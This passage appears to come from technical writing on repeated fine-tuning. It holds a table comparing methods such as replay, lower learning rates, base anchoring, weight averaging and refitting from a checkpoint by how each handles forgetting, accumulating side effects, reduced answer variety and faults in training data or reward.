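The table compares the methods on the main kinds of drift. The entries for variety and for faults in the data are based more on how the methods work than on direct tests.

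| Method | Forgetting | Side effects that add up over rounds | Less varied answers | Faults in the data or reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Reduces it for abilities that the old data cover | Corrects some, where old data show the right behaviour | Helps if the old samples are varied | Keeps old faults in training |
| Lower peak learning rate | Reduces it | Makes each round's share smaller | Slows the loss | Slows their effect |
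| Anchor fixed at the base | Reduces it on prompts like those in training | Limits the total | Limits the loss | Limits their effect |
| Averaging with the base each round | Reduces it | Makes old ones fade | Restores some variety | Weakens them, along with intended changes |
| On-policy data | Reduces it in each round | Makes each round's share smaller | Doesn't prevent it | No effect |
| Early exposure | Reduces it for the abilities exposed | Little effect | Little effect | Builds them into the base |
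| Refit from the starting checkpoint | Removes the chain's, adds that of one run | Removes those absent from the samples | Restores some variety | Keeps them unless the team filters the samples |
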